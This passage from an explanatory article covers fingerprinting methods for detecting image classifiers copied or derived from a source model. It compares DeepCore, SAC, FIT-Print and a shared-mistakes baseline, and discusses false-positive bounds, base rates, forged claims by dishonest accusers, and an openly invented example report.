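Their own fingerprint, unlike IPGuard's, uses images far from any decision boundary. For each class, an optimiser changes an image until the source is as confident as possible. Derived models tend to share some of this extreme confidence. For one CIFAR-10 class, the source's logit reached 67.4 after 300 rounds of optimisation. The logit for the same image was on average 58.9 lower in homologous models and 40.6 lower in derived models. Before optimisation, both groups' logits were only about 1 below the source's.

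The table compares this method, using the cosine similarities between a model's outputs, with four others. MetaFinger learns its images from a collection of example models, and FUAP adds one pattern to many images that changes the source's answer to most of them:

| Method | CIFAR-10, derived models missed | CIFAR-10, homologous models flagged | CIFAR-100, derived models missed | CIFAR-100, homologous models flagged |
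|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, misclassified images | 5% | 20% | 23% | 43% |
| SAC, CutMix | 21% | 10% | 61% | 52% |
| MetaFinger | 7% | 65% | 14% | 94% |
| FUAP | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| DeepCore | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

SAC had a perfect AUC in several of its own tests, so the drop shows how much the choice of independent models matters. The zeros for DeepCore are less certain, because Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds from the scores of existing models and don't describe a separate set for measuring errors. Their method also uses logits, which few services return, and they concede that a suspect's owner might notice the unnatural images.

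### What an experiment without false matches proves

If a test's true false-positive rate is p, it produces no false matches in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials, no false matches | Highest compatible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
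| 7 | 35% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 42 | 6.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A clean result in 42 trials therefore still allows a rate of nearly 7%. Wang and colleagues tested 42 mismatched pairs in their 2018 experiment with zero-feature images, but these pairs came from only seven suspects and seven sets of fingerprints. Each suspect's six scores were usually close together. If they were perfectly correlated, the experiment would amount to seven trials and allow a rate of 35%. The right figure lies between 7% and 35%.

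*The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which describes a fingerprint for language models, found no false positives in its calibration. To set its threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the false positive rate for each of three base models and uses the largest, rather than assuming a rate of zero. This accounts for the limited number of responses tested, but results from three base models are weak evidence of how a fourth would behave.

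### How many flagged suspects are really derived

The probability that a flagged suspect is derived depends on how common derived models are among the suspects, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose an owner tests 2,000 services, 100 of which derive from the owner's model, and the test flags 90% of derived models and 5% of independent ones. It flags 90 of the 100 derived services and 95 of the 1,900 independent ones, so about 49% of the 185 flagged services are derived.

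| Share derived before the test | False-positive rate | Share of flagged suspects that are derived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 5% | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 49% |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 95% |

Catching all derivatives instead of 90% of them would raise the 49% only to 51%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 83%. The last row might describe an owner who tests one service because a former employee took the weights there. The same score is much stronger evidence there than in a search through thousands of services. It is weaker evidence when the investigator has tried many candidates, unless the false-positive rate was calculated for the whole pool.

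A second test can help. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, a suspect flagged by both tests in the 1-in-20 case has a 94% probability of being derived. But both tests could wrongly flag an independent model because it was trained on the source's photographs, so the investigator needs to measure how often both flag the same independent model.

### A simple baseline that matches complex methods

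Godinot and colleagues asked whether elaborate fingerprints work better than simple ones. They divided each method into three parts so that they could compare and recombine them:

- **Queries** are the images to send. A method can choose ordinary images at random, make adversarial ones, pick images that the source misclassifies, or create many variations of one image.
- **Representation** is the form in which the method records the answers. It can keep the raw answers, compare the two answers in each pair, or compare every answer with every other, as SAC does.
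- **Detection** turns two models' representations into a verdict, using either a distance or a trained classifier. Both need results from unrelated models to set a threshold.

One study rebuilt IPGuard, SAC, ModelDiff and ZEST, then recombined their parts into about 100 new methods. Many did worse than the originals, but starting IPGuard's optimisation from photographs that the source model misclassifies raised its true-positive rate by about ten percentage points.

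The comparison used two existing benchmarks, each a collection of source models paired with derived and unrelated suspects. ModelReuse contains classifiers for flowers and dog breeds, and SACBench, from the SAC paper, contains CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The simple baseline takes images that the source gets wrong and counts how often the suspect gives the same wrong answer. Godinot and colleagues call it the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. It needs no gradients and no optimisation. It equalled the best existing methods on SACBench and the dog classifiers, and beat them on the flower classifiers. These are true-positive rates with 100 queries and a false-positive rate of at most 5%:

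| Type of suspect | Shared mistakes | SAC | IPGuard | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned copy | 91% | 92% | 94% | 71% |
| Extracted from probabilities | 78% | 81% | 64% | 46% |
| Extracted from labels | 46% | 59% | 12% | 7% |
| Extracted from labels, with adversarial training | 92% | 100% | 2% | 6% |

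Random photographs were enough to find every exact and fine-tuned copy, so a perfect score on those rows is weak evidence that a new method is good. The methods differ much more in how well they detect extracted models, and even SAC missed 41% of the ordinary models extracted from labels.

The benchmarks partly explain this. In SACBench, derived suspects repeat the source's mistakes much more often than unrelated ones do, which helps both SAC and the baseline. In ModelReuse, the two groups' rates overlap. Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and SAC and ModelDiff got worse between 100 and 400.

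Every method except random images and ZEST also found all the suspects transferred to a new task. Relying on this result would be risky for a service with its own list of classes, because the paper doesn't explain how methods that compare labels handle a change of classes.

### What the baseline guarantees

The single-query version flags the suspect if it repeats the source's mistake on one randomly chosen image and clears it otherwise. An exact copy always repeats the mistake, so the test never misses one. For any other model, Godinot and colleagues prove that

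probability of clearing it ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

Here α is the source's accuracy, α′ is the suspect's accuracy, and δ is the share of inputs on which they disagree. Suppose both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of inputs. The bound is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 0.5, so a single query clears the independent model at least half the time, compared with 15% of the time for a single random photograph.

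Out of 100 typical images, the suspect and the source each misclassify ten, and they disagree on 15. When they disagree and the source is right, the suspect must be wrong. This can happen on at most ten images, so the source must be wrong on at least five of the 15.

More queries strengthen the result only if the voting rule is suitable. Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which doesn't help in this example because an independent model might match half the time. Requiring at least 70 matches in 100 independent queries would wrongly flag such a model about four times in 100,000. A fine-tuned copy that repeats 90% of the source's mistakes would almost always reach that threshold.

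The guarantee weakens for the homologous models that cause the most trouble. If the two 90%-accurate models disagreed on only 10% of inputs, the bound would be zero. The guarantee also ensures detection only for exact copies. Godinot and colleagues say that resisting copiers who try to avoid detection is an open problem.

### When the accuser is dishonest

A dishonest accuser could choose fingerprint images that mislead most classifiers for a task, including independently trained ones, and present the matches as proof of copying.

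Liu and colleagues describe a procedure that prevents some of this. The owner registers a model and its fingerprint with a secure timestamp. In a dispute, a judge checks the registration, confirms that it predates any registration by the suspect, and runs the fingerprint on both models. The timestamp stops an accuser from designing a fingerprint around a suspect model that already exists, but an accuser can still register a fingerprint that will match models built later.

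False claims passed the mixed threshold for all six ownership schemes tested, including conferrable examples, and the stricter extracted threshold for five. With conferrable examples, the accuser's fingerprint matched an independent CIFAR-10 model on 94.3% of its images, above the extracted threshold of 87%. It matched Amazon's commercial face-analysis service on 68.4%, above a threshold of 36%. Even an accuser's model with 75% accuracy was enough to pass the mixed thresholds against a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy.

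The most practical defence is for the judge to train several independent models and reject any fingerprint that flags them as stolen. In their slides on the same work, *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues note that the judge can spread the cost of training these models over many disputes. They also want each request to be expensive, because an accuser could otherwise learn from repeated claims how to get past the judge's models.

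The judge could also make the fingerprint. With most fingerprinting methods, the judge can do this after a dispute arises, so an owner would only have to register the model beforehand. The builder of a suspect model can use adversarial training to reduce the risk of a false match. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false match from 94.3% to 32.5% but lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

Liu and colleagues concede that these defences can be resource-intensive and that there is no efficient, general defence. They also assumed that the accuser has data resembling the suspect's training data. They didn't test models trained on rare or private data, against which false claims might fail.

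An investigator can produce an equally misleading fingerprint by accident, because some optimised images also fool unrelated models. Testing the fingerprint on independent models before querying the suspect exposes the problem, whether it is deliberate or accidental.

### FIT-Print's targeted fingerprints

*FIT-Print* attributes false claims to the accuser's freedom to choose the fingerprint. Most methods check only whether two models give similar answers, and almost any two models can do so on very easy images. *FIT-Print* instead requires the suspect's answers to encode a particular message, such as the owner's logo reduced to 256 black or white squares. The owner registers the message, the model and the test images with a trusted third party.

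One version reads each of the 256 bits from a pair of images, an ordinary one and a slightly altered copy. The bit is 1 if the cosine similarity between the suspect's two outputs is at least 0.924, and −1 otherwise. The owner optimises the alterations until the source model and several modified copies of it produce the right bits. Because the test compares two outputs of the same suspect, it works even if the suspect has different classes from the source. A second version covers parts of an image and derives the bits from how much each part affects the entropy of the output.

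The verifier counts the wrong bits. If an unrelated model produced each bit as if by a fair coin flip, it would get about half the bits, or 128, wrong. The threshold is 0.316 of the bits, which allows 80 errors. A random message would have that few errors less than once in a billion attempts.

In the experiments, both versions identified all 48 derived models, including 12 transferred to new tasks, and flagged none of the 144 independent comparisons. The *FIT-Print* paper also reports how often each method flagged independent models before and after a dishonest accuser chose the fingerprints:

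| Method | Honest fingerprint | Dishonest fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 30.6% | 61.8% |
| SAC | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| ZEST | 7.6% | 29.5% |
| ModelDiff | 4.0% | 15.3% |
| FIT-Print, both versions | 0% | 0% |

The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the fair-coin assumption. With full outputs, independent models got 50% to 58% of the bits wrong on average, which is consistent with that assumption. When the suspect returned only labels, the average for the first version fell to 36.9%. If each bit were wrong with that probability, independently of the others, an unrelated model would pass the threshold about 3.5% of the time, so the theoretical bound can be far too optimistic. The label-only test found no false positives, but even 144 independent trials without a false match would only rule out rates above about 2%, and these 144 comparisons reuse the same models.

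*FIT-Print* concedes that the registry it needs doesn't exist yet and that it has no formal proof of resistance to false claims. It also leaves open how to recognise a transferred model from labels alone.

### What a report should contain

Readers of an accusation should be able to check how the investigator reached it. The report should state the exact claim, because a test for frozen layers and a test for extraction have different error rates. It should also list every set of weights in the candidate pool, describe what access the investigator had to the suspect classifier, and give every candidate's score, including the low ones.

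The investigator should fix the pool, fingerprints and threshold before querying the suspect. Otherwise they could try several fingerprint sets and report only the one that matched. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if the files do, lets them prove later that nobody replaced the files. The report should also include the control results, the number and type of models used to estimate each error rate, and the upper bound on the false-positive rate.

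The following report is invented, including all its numbers. It concerns the five-flower service and uses zero-feature images, for which a low Gini coefficient supports a match:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The service uses the frozen feature layers of InceptionV3 (2015 weights) with one new final layer. |
| Reason for testing | The service was one of 40 flower classifiers in a routine search. There was no other evidence of copying. |
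| Candidate pool | VGG-Face, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 (2015), Inception-ResNetV2, MobileNet |
| Access | Five class probabilities to four decimal places, with no known temperature or image processing |
| Fingerprints | Ten images per candidate; hash published on 2 March, first query on 9 March |
| Average G for each candidate | InceptionV3 0.031; Inception-ResNetV2 0.64; MobileNet 0.66; ResNet50 0.69; VGG-Face 0.71; VGG19 0.73; VGG16 0.74 |
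| Controls | Images made for InceptionV3 (2016), DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0 gave 0.68 to 0.77. Ordinary flower photographs had a median of 0.76. |
| Threshold | Name the lowest-scoring candidate if its average G is below 0.08; set on 60 derived and 60 independent classifiers |
| True-positive rate | 54 of 60 other derived classifiers (90%), all with frozen layers |
| False-positive rate | The procedure named a candidate for 1 of 120 other independent classifiers (0.8%; upper bound 3.9% at 95% confidence). Forty of them used the same flower photographs as the service, and 40 used the InceptionV3 architecture with new weights. |
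| Result | InceptionV3 (2015) matches. If 1 in 20 such services derive from a candidate, the probability that this one does is about 85%, or 55% at the upper bound of the false-positive rate. |
| Next step | Repeat the test with a second registered fingerprint set, then ask the provider for its training records. |

The gap between 55% and 85% comes only from testing 120 independent classifiers instead of many more. The proposed next step follows the advice in *LiteGuard*, which treats a match as grounds for making further queries, gathering other kinds of evidence and, if necessary, asking a third party to decide.
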